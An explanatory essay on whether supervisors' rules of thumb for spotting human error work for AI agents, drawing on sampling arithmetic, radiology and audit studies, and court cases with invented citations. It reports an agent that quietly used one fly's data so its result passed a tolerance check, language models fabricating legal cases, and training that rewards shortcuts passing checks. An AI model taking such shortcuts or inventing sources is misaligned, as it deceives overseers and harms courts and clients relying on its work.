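# Do supervisors' rules of thumb about human error work for AI agents?

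## Checking delegated work without reading all of it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a code interpreter. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep accounts, and the people who delegate this work have to decide whether to rely on the results. Suppose a manager receives 500 reconciled invoices from an agent and has time to check only 50. She needs to know which 50 to check, and what she can conclude about the other 450 if she finds no errors in those.

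Supervisors of people have long had the same problem, and they mostly handle it with rules of thumb. They look harder at a new hire's work, at work finished at the end of a double shift, and at entries the bookkeeper said she wasn't sure about. Such a rule is called an error heuristic, and supervisors use it to judge where mistakes are likely and so what to check. The observable sign it relies on, such as tiredness, inexperience or hesitation, is called a cue. Whether these cues predict an agent's errors is a separate empirical question from how well they predict human error.

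A trajectory is the full record of the steps an agent or worker took to reach a result, and the outcome is the state of things at the end. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The trajectory may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A manager who has read only the message has not checked the outcome.

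In an outcome spot-check, a supervisor inspects a sample of finished work without reviewing how the agent or worker produced it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they also set limits on an agent's actions before it starts, plan the task with it and watch it run.

Reading whole trajectories is slow. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to name the two US cities where presidents were born that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce an answer of two place names, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

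According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the figures don't measure how many errors users catch.

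### The argument from human delegation

Erik Schluntz, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that supervising work without reading all of it is ordinary management. He was speaking in Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*, a talk about putting code into service that no human has read line by line. In his examples, a chief technology officer writes acceptance tests for the work of an expert whose field she doesn't know. A product manager can't read all the engineers' code, but he can use the product. A chief executive who isn't an accountant gains confidence in the whole financial model by checking a few key facts and slices of data that he does understand.

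Schluntz argued that managers have for centuries checked work without reading all of it, and that a person who supervises an agent needs what they needed, a layer of the work she can verify without understanding what lies underneath. He added that agents are taking on longer and longer tasks, and that once an agent produces a week's work at a time, anyone who insists on reading every line becomes the bottleneck.

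In 1976, the economists Jensen and Meckling described the agency costs that arise when a principal has someone else act for him. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on bonding (guarantees of good conduct), and some value is still lost because the agent makes different decisions than the principal would have. They called this last cost residual loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the scheme to AI agents: when agents have wider rights to act, monitoring costs fall because the principal reviews less, and residual loss rises because more actions can go wrong. On this accounting, reading everything can also be a mistake, because at some point another hour of review costs more than the errors it prevents.

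The argument is a sound reply to anyone who demands that humans read every step, but it doesn't show that the checks that work on people will also work on agents. The chief executive relies on more than his spot-check. The accountant trained for years, can lose her licence, and will probably tell him if the figures don't add up. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the economic theory and common law of agency developed around people, and that their mechanisms may be harder to apply to AI.

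Schluntz's own main example also involved much more than a spot-check. His team merged a 22,000-line change into the code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, after days of human work on the requirements. The team kept most of the change to parts of the system that nothing else depends on, read the parts that mattered, ran long stress tests, and designed inputs and outputs that a human could easily verify. He says they ended up as confident in it as in any other change, but he doesn't report how many defects surfaced later. He concedes one exception, technical debt (code that works now but will be hard to change later), which he thinks nobody can yet assess without reading the code.

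Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the opposite view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that rests on earlier studies. They argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. For example, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory as it tested agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. The agent used one fly's data instead of the whole group's. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the steps.

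How much this weakens the case for spot-checks depends on what the manager needs the result for. If she needs only that one number, it is right. But if she plans to run the agent on a hundred more videos, the shortcut will eventually use an untypical fly and give a wrong result. To catch that from the result alone, she would need the true average for comparison. The laboratory had it because the task was a test, but a manager would be unlikely to delegate work if she already had the answer.

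### Selection, recognition and dependence

A spot-check can fail in three separate places, so it rests on three conditions.

The selection condition requires that cues point to the riskier items. If tired workers make more mistakes, a manager who checks invoices from the end of a long shift will find more errors per hour than one who picks invoices at random. If the cue is unrelated to error, she will do no better than random checking, and if it points to the safer items, she will do worse while still feeling diligent.

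Inspecting even a well-chosen item helps only if the check exposes its fault, and the chance that it does is the recognition rate. A manager who checks only the format of invoice numbers will miss an invented number in the usual format, however many invoices they inspect. Looking the number up in the supplier's records would expose it, so the recognition rate depends on the check as much as on the person doing it.

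Dependence matters because the manager has to judge the 450 invoices that nobody opens by the ones that were checked. This works if the same process produced both. If the agent handled dollar and euro invoices by different steps, fifty clean dollar invoices are weak evidence about the euro ones.

### What a sample of fifty can find

The arithmetic for the simplest case is short. Let p be the error rate, the chance that any one item contains a fault, and let s be the recognition rate. One check then turns up a fault with probability p × s and turns up nothing with probability 1 − p × s. If the items are independent of each other, n checks all turn up nothing with probability (1 − p × s)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is what remains:

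1 − (1 − p × s)^n

Suppose 2% of the invoices contain a fault and the manager checks 50 at random. If she recognises every fault she sees, s is 1 and her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If she recognises only one in five, her chance is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%. The agent has made the same number of errors in both cases, but in the second she will most likely find none and pass the batch.

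A recognition rate of one in five may look pessimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured something close to s for computer code. They asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent, and on some tasks they planted a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

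The participants repaired 28 of 71 such defects, about 39%, and noticed four more that they failed to repair. The share they repaired ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Stronger reviewers would do better (the seven advanced programmers repaired 57%), and the researchers chose the defects themselves, so 39% is not a general rate. Still, the result makes a recognition rate near 1 look like a poor default assumption.

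Here are the study's average and its two extremes in the formula, beside the two cases above, with the error rate still at 2%:

| Recognition rate (s) | Chance of finding at least one fault in 50 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 64% | 149 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 199 |
| 0.39 | 32% | 383 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 748 |
| 0.08 | 8% | 1,871 |

If s is 0.20, the manager would need to check more invoices than the batch contains. Even if she checked all 500, she would have about a 13% chance of finding nothing.

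A good cue raises the other factor, p, which is really the error rate among the items she picks. If a cue led her to invoices with an error rate of 10% instead of 2%, her chance would climb back to 64% even at a recognition rate of 0.20, because the fivefold increase in the error rate exactly offsets the fivefold drop in recognition. But a cue that led her to the safest invoices, with an error rate of 0.5%, would leave her with a 22% chance even if she recognized every error.

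These figures give the chance of finding at least one fault, which is much higher than the chance of finding them all. A batch of 500 with an error rate of 2% contains about ten faults, and a random tenth of it contains about one of them, so a spot-check can show that a batch has faults, but finding and fixing the rest takes further work. The formula also treats errors in different invoices as independent, which is wrong when one misreading affects many items.

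### Do AI mistakes give any warning?

The invoice manager's old cues are useful only if an agent's errors leave similar traces. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that they do not. People, they write, tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know. Someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others, and will often say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. People's mistakes also rise and fall with fatigue and distraction. Institutions rely on these patterns. Casinos, for instance, rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do the same task for too long.

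Language models, on their account, break the pattern in two ways. A model's errors come at seemingly random times and do not cluster around particular topics, and its answers sound just as confident when they are badly wrong as when they are right. If so, a manager gains nothing by concentrating on the hard invoices or waiting for a sign of doubt. She may also miss more of the errors in the work she checks, if she mistakes a confident tone for a correct answer.

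If errors are spread evenly over all topics, as Schneier and Sanders claim, the error heuristics would fail, but random spot-checks would work fairly well. The manager could draw her 50 invoices at random and trust the formula, provided the errors were also independent of each other. Schneier and Sanders do not claim independence, and errors that don't cluster by topic can still depend on each other.

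They hedge more than their title suggests. They note that some of the odd behavior is also human, since small changes in wording can swing a model's answer just as they swing people's answers in opinion polls. They also expect some of the safeguards that people use on each other to help with AI. They argue from examples and give no measurements of how errors are distributed. The essay covers models from early 2025, most of which were answering questions rather than carrying out long jobs with tools.

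It is best treated as a hypothesis that can be tested. If it is right, agents should fail about as often on easy, familiar items as on hard ones, and should hesitate no more where they are wrong than where they are right. An early finding fits poorly with the prediction about hesitation. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests at least some link between difficulty and expressed doubt. Anthropic adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and a pause helps a supervisor choose what to check only if it comes near the error.

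## What fatigue, inexperience and hesitation predict in human work

The cues that supervisors rely on vary a great deal in how well they predict human error. Tiredness, which most people would probably name first, has weaker evidence behind it than its reputation suggests.

### Fatigue

Radiology is a good field for studying fatigue because radiologists read images all day and researchers can check each reading against a known answer. Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors still in training) look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day of clinical work and once after one. According to *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, the readers reported more fatigue and eye strain in the late session, and their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

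Each figure is an area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen image with a fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen image without one. So the readers got about 11.5% of such comparisons wrong when fresh and 14.8% when tired, about 1.3 times as many. The difference is statistically significant. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that a second experiment, in which 44 readers looked for lung nodules in CT scans, confirmed it.

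The difference is still small for a supervisor. Suppose that tiredness raised the error rate among the manager's invoices by the same factor, from 2% to 2.6%. If she recognized every fault and checked 50 invoices from the end of the day, she would have a 73% chance of finding at least one faulty invoice, compared with 64% for 50 invoices from the morning. The cue is worth using if it adds no work or expense.

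The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues (2023) found no statistically significant rise in errors on evening or night shifts, for specialists or residents. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found that junior radiologists' emergency reports needed correction slightly less often at night than by day, though this difference was also not significant. Earlier research had found more errors late in the night shift.

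The hospital's schedule may explain the second result. It caps shifts at 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The night shift was also quieter, with about 20 reports an hour compared with 26 by day. If the rest rules have already removed most of the effect, night work no longer predicts much, and a supervisor has little reason to check it harder. Correction rates also depend on what the correcting doctor notices, so they can leave out errors that both doctors made.

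Another well-known study of fatigue measured decisions rather than errors. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted fewer requests as each session went on, and more again after a food break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Favorable rulings also take longer, and Glöckner later showed with simulations that part of the decline could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break. Even if tiredness caused the whole decline, we couldn't tell whether tired judges made more mistakes or fewer, because nobody knows which rulings were wrong.

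Research on doctors' decisions has the same difficulty. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 outpatient physicians. As a group, they tended to order more tests in the first hour, but the differences were significant for only a minority of them, and an extra test may be wasteful or good care. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) studied whether Australian family doctors prescribe antibiotics, benzodiazepines and opioids more often as the day goes on. Doctors often overprescribe these drugs, but many of the prescriptions are correct. A rise in the afternoon would show that prescribing habits change, but a supervisor would still have to find out which prescriptions were mistakes.

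### Inexperience and the size of a cue

J.C. Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985. Analysts use it in nuclear plants, railways and hospitals to estimate how likely a worker is to get a task wrong. They first pick one of nine generic task types, each with a basic error probability, and then select the conditions that apply from a list of 38 error-producing conditions, such as time pressure.

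Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most it would raise the error probability if it applied in full. Because conditions often apply only in part, the analyst also judges a proportion between 0 and 1. For each condition, she multiplies the basic probability by:

(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

Suppose a task has a basic error probability of 1%. Unfamiliarity with the task has a multiplier of 17. If the worker is about half unfamiliar with it, the factor is (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9, and the probability rises to 9%. Time pressure has a multiplier of 11. If the worker is also under slight time pressure, and the analyst puts the proportion at 0.2, that factor is (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, and the probability rises to 27%.

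These multipliers allow cues to be compared. The table applies some of them at full strength to a batch of invoices with an ordinary error rate of 2%. The last column uses the recognition rate of 0.39 that Dissanayake and colleagues measured for programmers. HEART's multipliers don't come from invoice work, so the table illustrates how useful a cue of a given size is.

| Condition | HEART multiplier | Error rate among marked invoices | Chance of finding at least one fault in 50 |
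|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 32% |
| 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.2 | 2.4% | 38% |
| Boredom | 1.4 | 2.8% | 42% |
| Worst time of day rather than best | 2.4 | 4.8% | 61% |
| Distraction | 4 | 8% | 80% |
| Time pressure | 11 | 22% | 99% |
| Unfamiliar task | 17 | 34% | over 99% |

Bell and Williams (2016) estimated the multipliers in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They searched about 25,000 papers and other sources for measurements of human error and kept 180 papers that met their criteria. For each condition, they estimated the worst case from the data, with some expert judgment about outliers, so a typical effect should be smaller than the multiplier in the table.

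They concluded that 32 of the 38 original conditions and multipliers were fit for purpose. But they counted a multiplier as fit if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, and the second is weak confirmation. They also acknowledge that the size of the effects is less certain than their existence or order. Williams was reviewing his own method, and his company paid for part of the work.

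The order matters most to a supervisor, and it puts unfamiliarity far above lost sleep. The figure for sleep, a 20% rise in errors per sleepless day, may be too low for some work. It is hard to reconcile with *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, which notes that sleep deprivation affects certain mental tasks as much as alcohol does. But the figure would have to be too low by a factor of about fourteen before lost sleep mattered as much as never having done the task.

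Tiredness is also an ambiguous cue because it depends on both the time of day and the hours worked. Bell and Williams report that human reliability peaks at around four in the afternoon and is lowest at around three in the morning. Huhtanen and colleagues found that 18% of the missed diagnoses in their study occurred between three and five in the afternoon, which they attribute to fatigue. That percentage means little unless we know what share of all readings were done in those hours. Still, a manager who relied on the time of day would skip checking invoices processed at four in the afternoon, while one who relied on hours worked would check them.

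Unfamiliarity depends on the person and the task together. A new hire who has spent his first month on customs refunds is more familiar with them than a bookkeeper who has never handled one in twenty years. Supervisors usually can't see unfamiliarity directly, so they go by job title or start date, which predict errors less well.

Those substitutes gave mixed results in the radiology studies. Huhtanen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between specialists and residents in detecting fractures, although earlier research had found specialists more accurate. In Krupinski's experiment, detection fell more among residents late in the day. Perhaps inexperience matters more when people are tired. If so, the useful cue would be a new worker at the end of a shift, but one experiment is weak evidence for that.

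### Hesitation

Tiredness and inexperience describe a worker or a shift, but hesitation can point to a single item, so it would be the most useful of the three cues if it were reliable. It works only if the worker senses that she may be wrong and shows it, and the supervisor notices. Psychologists have studied each of these steps.

Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 factual questions each, such as the sport in which teams compete for the Stanley Cup. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, report that students who answered without a filler took 2.23 seconds to reach their final answer, compared with 2.65 seconds for those who said "uh" and 8.83 seconds for those who said "um". The students seemed to know how long the search would take before they had found the answer, and to choose the filler accordingly. By this measure, "um" is a strong sign of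 a difficult search, while "uh" is barely a sign of one.

People who have to search hard for an answer may still get it right. Clark and Fox Tree studied recorded conversations and found that people use fillers for delays of almost any kind. They say "um" when they can't find a word, when they are about to correct themselves, or when they haven't decided which drink to accept from a host. A supervisor who treated every "um" as doubt would check a lot of sound work.

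In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) examined whether listeners can read these signs. Listeners used them to make adequate estimates of how certain a speaker was, according to the summary in Krahmer and Swerts (2005), *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*.

Krahmer and Swerts then filmed a version of the experiment in which 20 adults and 21 children aged seven or eight answered factual questions. The speakers then rated how sure they were that they would recognize the right answer to each question, and took a multiple-choice test. Uncertain adults used more fillers, delayed longer, spoke with a higher intonation, raised their eyebrows more and pulled more faces. Uncertain children showed similar but fainter signs. Other people who watched the recordings judged the adults' uncertainty more accurately than the children's.

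So the cue works only when speakers show the usual signs of hesitation, and even among people, not everyone does. It also favors fluent speakers over halting ones. In *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (2025), people watched videos of speakers giving directions and rated the fluent ones as more knowledgeable. The same tendency benefits a fluent speaker who doesn't know the way.

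The first step, in which the person has to sense that she is wrong, is probably the weakest. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that she could recognize an answer she can't recall. According to Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), many experiments show that this feeling predicts later recognition better than chance, but far from perfectly.

Koriat (1995) argues in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* that people judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind when they search for it, not by checking whether the answer is in memory. The feeling of knowing is therefore only as accurate as what comes to mind. Someone trying to name the capital of Australia may think at once of Sydney, with its harbor and opera house, and feel sure of it, though the capital is Canberra. Human confidence is systematically misleading on questions like this,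 where a wrong answer comes easily, so a comparison with AI shouldn't assume that people never make fluent, confident mistakes.

Most delegated work also arrives in writing, without the pauses and facial expressions that can show hesitation. A manager reading a bookkeeper's file sees only the doubts the bookkeeper chose to write down, perhaps as a query in the margin. Whether such a note appears depends on the bookkeeper's willingness to admit doubt as well as on having felt it.

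### How auditors use the cues

Some of these cues appear in binding rules for auditors. In the United States, a partner who runs the audit of a public company must follow *AS 1201*, the supervision standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). To decide how closely to supervise, the partner must consider the nature of the company, the work each team member will do, the risk of a material misstatement (an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors), and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. Lawyers have a similar rule that ties supervision to experience.

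The standard leaves out tiredness and working hours, which fits the evidence better than a common-sense rule might. Its criterion of "knowledge, skill, and ability" is also better than a start date because a partner can take it to mean ability at the particular work, though the partner still has to apply it that way. In an example that the PCAOB uses to explain how firms should trace the causes of a deficient audit, the partner appeared to rely heavily on a senior manager who was new to the team. The manager's rank suggested experience, but being new to the team was a reason to look more closely.

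The standard addresses hesitation by requiring team members to speak up. They have to bring significant accounting and auditing issues to the partner, and each of them is responsible for raising concerns or disagreements about significant matters. The partner therefore has to guess less from pauses and facial expressions, though a team member who doesn't notice a problem can't report it. If a report by a specialist whom the audit firm employs contains a disclaimer or limitation that affects how the auditor can use it, the auditor ordinarily has to do further work.

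The partner also sees much more than the result. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures met their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The documentation is a partial record of the steps the team took. An audit partner who only spot-checked a few final figures because a junior had produced them would break the rule that requires him to take the junior's skill into account.

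### Inspection as deterrence

With people, a spot-check can also prevent faults. A clerk who knows that the manager checks one invoice in ten has a reason to be careful with all of them.

Economists describe the simplest version of this as the rational cheater model. An employee cheats if what he gains is more than what he can expect to lose. Let g be the gain from one false entry, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. He cheats when:

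g > q × F

In the manager's case, q is the share of invoices she checks times her recognition rate. If she checks 50 of 500 and recognizes 39% of the faults she sees, q is 0.1 × 0.39, or 3.9%. The penalty then has to be about 26 times the gain before honesty is the better choice. A poor recognition rate weakens deterrence as well as detection, at least once employees notice how little she catches.

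*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested the model in a telephone call center whose employees asked people to donate to a nonprofit. The callers could cheat by recording pledges that nobody had made, and the company could catch them by calling the supposed donors back. The researchers varied the monitoring and observed how the callers' behavior changed. There were 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

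A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when monitoring was weaker, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change. The threat of inspection made no difference to those who were honest anyway, and MIT Sloan Management Review warns that monitoring can harm their morale.

Unlike false pledges, most of the errors a manager worries about aren't deliberate, so deterrence can prevent them only if more care would have. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* came close to testing this in a field experiment that paid students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. It also made the students less punctual, whatever the penalties, and about 10% of them stole coins whether or not their work was monitored. Deterrence does work on people, but inconsistently, and it can reduce effort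 on whatever the supervisor isn't checking.

This response to monitoring has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent. The callers changed their behavior because they learned how much monitoring there was and had something to lose. An agent has no wages or job at stake, and it starts each run with no record of earlier inspections unless someone gives it one. The manager could tell the agent that she will check its work, and this might change what it does, since wording affects a model's output. But she would have to test whether it lowers the error rate, and the call-center results give her no reason to expect that it will.

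Training is a closer parallel, because developers reward a model for outputs that pass their checks, and this changes how it behaves later on tasks that nobody inspects. But most training happens before the manager uses the agent, and her spot-checks play no part in it. Training also has the weakness of the coin experiment, because a model may learn whatever passes the check, including shortcuts that the check can't distinguish from good work. The manager's inspections could still deter the company that sells the agent if the contract makes it pay for errors, but that again works through people, and only as fast as the company improves its product.

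The threat of inspection could prevent more errors than inspection finds. Suppose a clerk's error rate would be 3% without inspections and is 2% with them. Across 500 invoices, the threat prevents five errors, while inspecting 50 of the invoices finds about one, even if the manager recognizes every error she sees. If she gives the invoices to an agent and keeps checking one in ten, she still finds about one error but may no longer prevent the five.

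## Court filings with invented citations: what the reviewers checked

Lawyers in American courts support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation gives the case's name, the volume or database where it appears and usually the page that supports the point, so anyone with access to a legal database can look it up in minutes. In recent years, judges have received many filings that cite cases no court ever decided. Language models can fabricate such cases, with convincing names and dates.

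These filings are useful evidence about supervision because judges often make the lawyers explain who wrote the document, who reviewed it and what the reviewers checked. In each of the four cases below, though, the supervisor dealt with a lawyer rather than directly with any AI tool, and judged the work by what they knew about that lawyer.

### A spot-check in a four-step review

In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Arizona examined a brief filed for a woman in a Social Security case. Her law firm described its review process to the court. The owner screens each case for merit, and a managing paralegal assigns the brief to a writer. A supervising attorney then reviews the arguments, formatting and citations, and spot-checks the legal authorities. The owner reviews and edits the brief before the firm files it.

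The firm gave this brief to an outside attorney with strong qualifications in Social Security law, whom the owner later called "experienced and credentialed". It also sent her another court's warning about AI-generated citations and had her confirm receipt. The supervising attorney told the owner that the arguments were "great" but that one medical opinion was improperly evaluated and one analysis needed more work. The owner replied that the brief was late. They discussed it, and the firm filed it in May 2025.

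The supervising attorney read the brief and found faults in its legal reasoning. Someone who knows the field can spot such faults from the brief alone. To discover that a case doesn't exist or doesn't contain the words attributed to it, she has to look up the case.

The court went through all 19 places where the brief cites a case. Its remarks fall into these groups:

| What the court found | Citations |
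|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 3 |
| The case is real but does not support the point | 4 |
| The case is real but the quotation is wholly or partly invented | 5 |
| The case is real, with a slight misquotation or arguable support | 2 |
| Sound, apart from small slips | 5 |

The court counted 5 to 7 citations as sound, which leaves 12 to 14 that were not. The government's lawyers had good reason to attack the brief, but they reported none of these faults. They objected to only one citation, arguing that the decision relied on outdated regulations, and that case was real and correctly quoted. Like the supervising attorney, they had apparently looked for weak legal arguments.

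A lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The court found that the owner had broken this rule. It removed her from the case, struck the brief and ordered her to write to the three judges whose names were attached to the invented cases. It vacated part of the order in January 2026, on other grounds according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (2026).

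The court also inferred from the number of bad citations that the supervising attorney had not followed the firm's review process. The court did not state in its order how many citations she sampled or how she checked them, so the case is not a clear example of someone doing a spot-check and missing the bad citations. But the court's list is enough to calculate how often such a check would have failed.

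### What three citations would have revealed

Suppose the supervising attorney had drawn three of the 19 citations at random and looked up only whether each case exists. Sixteen of the citations lead to real cases. The chance that all three of hers do is:

16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 = 58%

She would therefore have found an invented case 42% of the time. (The chance changes with each draw because she wouldn't pick the same citation twice, so the result differs slightly from the formula in the first section.)

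Now suppose that she had opened each of the three cases at the cited page and compared it with the quotation and with the point it was meant to support. If seven of the 19 citations were sound, the chance of drawing three sound ones is:

7/19 × 6/18 × 5/17 = 4%

She would have found a fault at least 96% of the time, and 99% if only five citations were sound. The table gives the chances for other sample sizes, counting 12 citations as faulty.

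| Citations drawn at random | Chance of finding an invented case by looking up names | Chance of finding any fault by reading the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 63% |
| 3 | 42% | 96% |
| 5 | 62% | over 99% |
| 12 | 96% | 100% |

Reading one case would have been about as likely to expose a problem as looking up five case names. Looking up names exposes only 3 of the 12 to 14 faults, or 21% to 25%. Reading a case takes longer than finding it, but on a brief like this one it is the better use of a supervisor's time if it takes less than five times as long.

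If the firm's spot-check meant reading a few cases, the court was almost certainly right to infer that nobody did it, because reading three at random would have missed every fault at most 4% of the time. But if it meant looking up three case names, the supervising attorney could have followed the process faithfully and would probably still have found nothing.

The invented cases were the 12th, 17th and 18th citations in the brief, so a supervisor who looked up the first eleven in order would have found only real cases. Looking up eleven at random would have given a better chance of finding an invented one.

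These chances are high because the brief had so many faults. If a brief with 20 citations contained a single invented case and no other faults, a supervisor who checked three citations at random would find it only 15% of the time, however carefully she read them.

### After the first fault

In another case from 2025, Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm in California. A special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, had to decide whether State Farm could withhold certain documents. Two law firms represented Lacey. A lawyer at one used AI tools to generate an outline that included legal research, and sent it to lawyers at the other, who worked the material into a ten-page brief. They didn't know AI had been used and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and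 at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

Here, looking up the names of three randomly chosen cases would have revealed an invented one 21% of the time, and reading the three cases would have revealed some fault 72% of the time.

The brief had half persuaded the special master, so he looked up several of the decisions it cited to learn more about them, rather than choosing citations at random. He couldn't verify two. One was an invented case, and the other was a real case that did not contain the quoted passage. He emailed the lawyers, who sent a new version the same day without the two citations and said they had included them inadvertently. The new version still contained about half a dozen other errors.

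One of the partners later explained that he had thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations. He had attributed it to the formatting and filing difficulties his colleagues were having that day. This would have been a sensible explanation for a clerical slip, such as uploading an old draft, because such a slip needn't affect anything else.

But two faults among a handful of citations are also evidence about the ones nobody has looked up. Even if the special master had checked as many as ten, two bad ones would suggest an error rate of one in five, or three or four more among the remaining 17. This estimate is rough because he picked the citations that interested him, but it is still better than assuming there were no more, as the lawyers did when they fixed only the two he had found.

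The Arizona firm also rechecked its brief after the US District Court for the District of Arizona questioned it. The owner reported a "thorough" review of the authorities and submitted a table of corrections. According to the court, the table left out two misquotations of one case, an unsupported claim about another, and a wrong page number. The review therefore caught at most 9 of 12 faults, or 11 of 14, even though the firm knew that a judge would read the result. Checking every citation removes the risk that a sample will miss the faulty ones, but the checker may still not recognize every fault.

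The review missed three serious faults, all involving two real cases that the brief cites three times each. Perhaps someone confirmed each case only once, which would be a natural way for a person to save time when checking a list of names. But that check would miss errors where a case supports one sentence in the brief and not another.

The court also noticed that the firm had given the contractor other filings to draft, but its plans didn't include rechecking them. It therefore ordered the owner to send its decision to every judge with one of her cases. Lacey's lawyers failed to infer that a fault in one piece of work is a reason to check whatever else came from the same source.

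### Experience and trust

Rule 5.1 of New York's Rules of Professional Conduct covers how closely lawyers must supervise, much like the auditors' standard in the previous section. How much supervision is reasonable depends partly on how experienced the supervised lawyer is, how much work the matter involves and how likely ethical problems are.

Kevins (2026) applied the rule to an inexperienced lawyer's filing in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, a lawsuit over a house that collapsed during construction. Linda Kevins is a trial judge in Suffolk County. The filing, submitted for the architect by an associate who had joined the bar 14 months earlier, cited two cases that didn't exist, included an invented quotation and misstated two real cases. The associate had copied large parts of it from a brief in an unrelated lawsuit, and another judge had already criticized that brief's author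 for citing nonexistent cases.

In this case, the cue was a good guide. The associate was new, and the rule called for her supervisor to take that into account. He told the court that, from his level of review, he had seen no indication that she had plagiarized the work or misused AI. If he had looked up the citations, he would have found no source for two of them. The opposing lawyers found the problem instead.

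Kevins decided that the supervisor had broken Rule 5.1 because he didn't know how to use AI tools, and so couldn't supervise the associate's use of a new AI version of Westlaw, a legal database. This seems to miss what went wrong, because a lawyer who has never used an AI tool can still look up a cited case in a database and see that nothing comes up.

Whether the associate used AI is also uncertain. She denied it, and said she had found the other brief on Westlaw and copied from it without checking its sources. Kevins was not convinced, partly because the filing was so poorly adapted to the case, but copying from a brief in another lawsuit would also explain that. The answer makes little difference to the supervisor, since the same check would have exposed the invented cases either way.

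In *Hill v. Workday*, an associate at a small California firm used an AI research tool and, in July 2025, filed a letter brief that cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented another. The firm's managing lawyer had trained her and worked with her for seven years, through trials and arbitrations. His name was also on the brief, but he hadn't read it.

He told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could invent cases, but he had also read the vendor's disclaimer about its accuracy. Kevins cites research that gave good reason to doubt such a promise. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested AI research products from two large legal publishers and found that the Lexis product hallucinated in 17% of its responses and the Westlaw product in 33%. Those products have since changed,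 so these figures don't show the error rate of current tools.

The California court fined the managing lawyer $1,001 for failing to supervise. It held that a supervising lawyer should, at a minimum, read and understand every filing and check that its citations are accurate. The managing lawyer had called the false citation a single, isolated event, but the court replied that even one fake citation is serious enough for a sanction.

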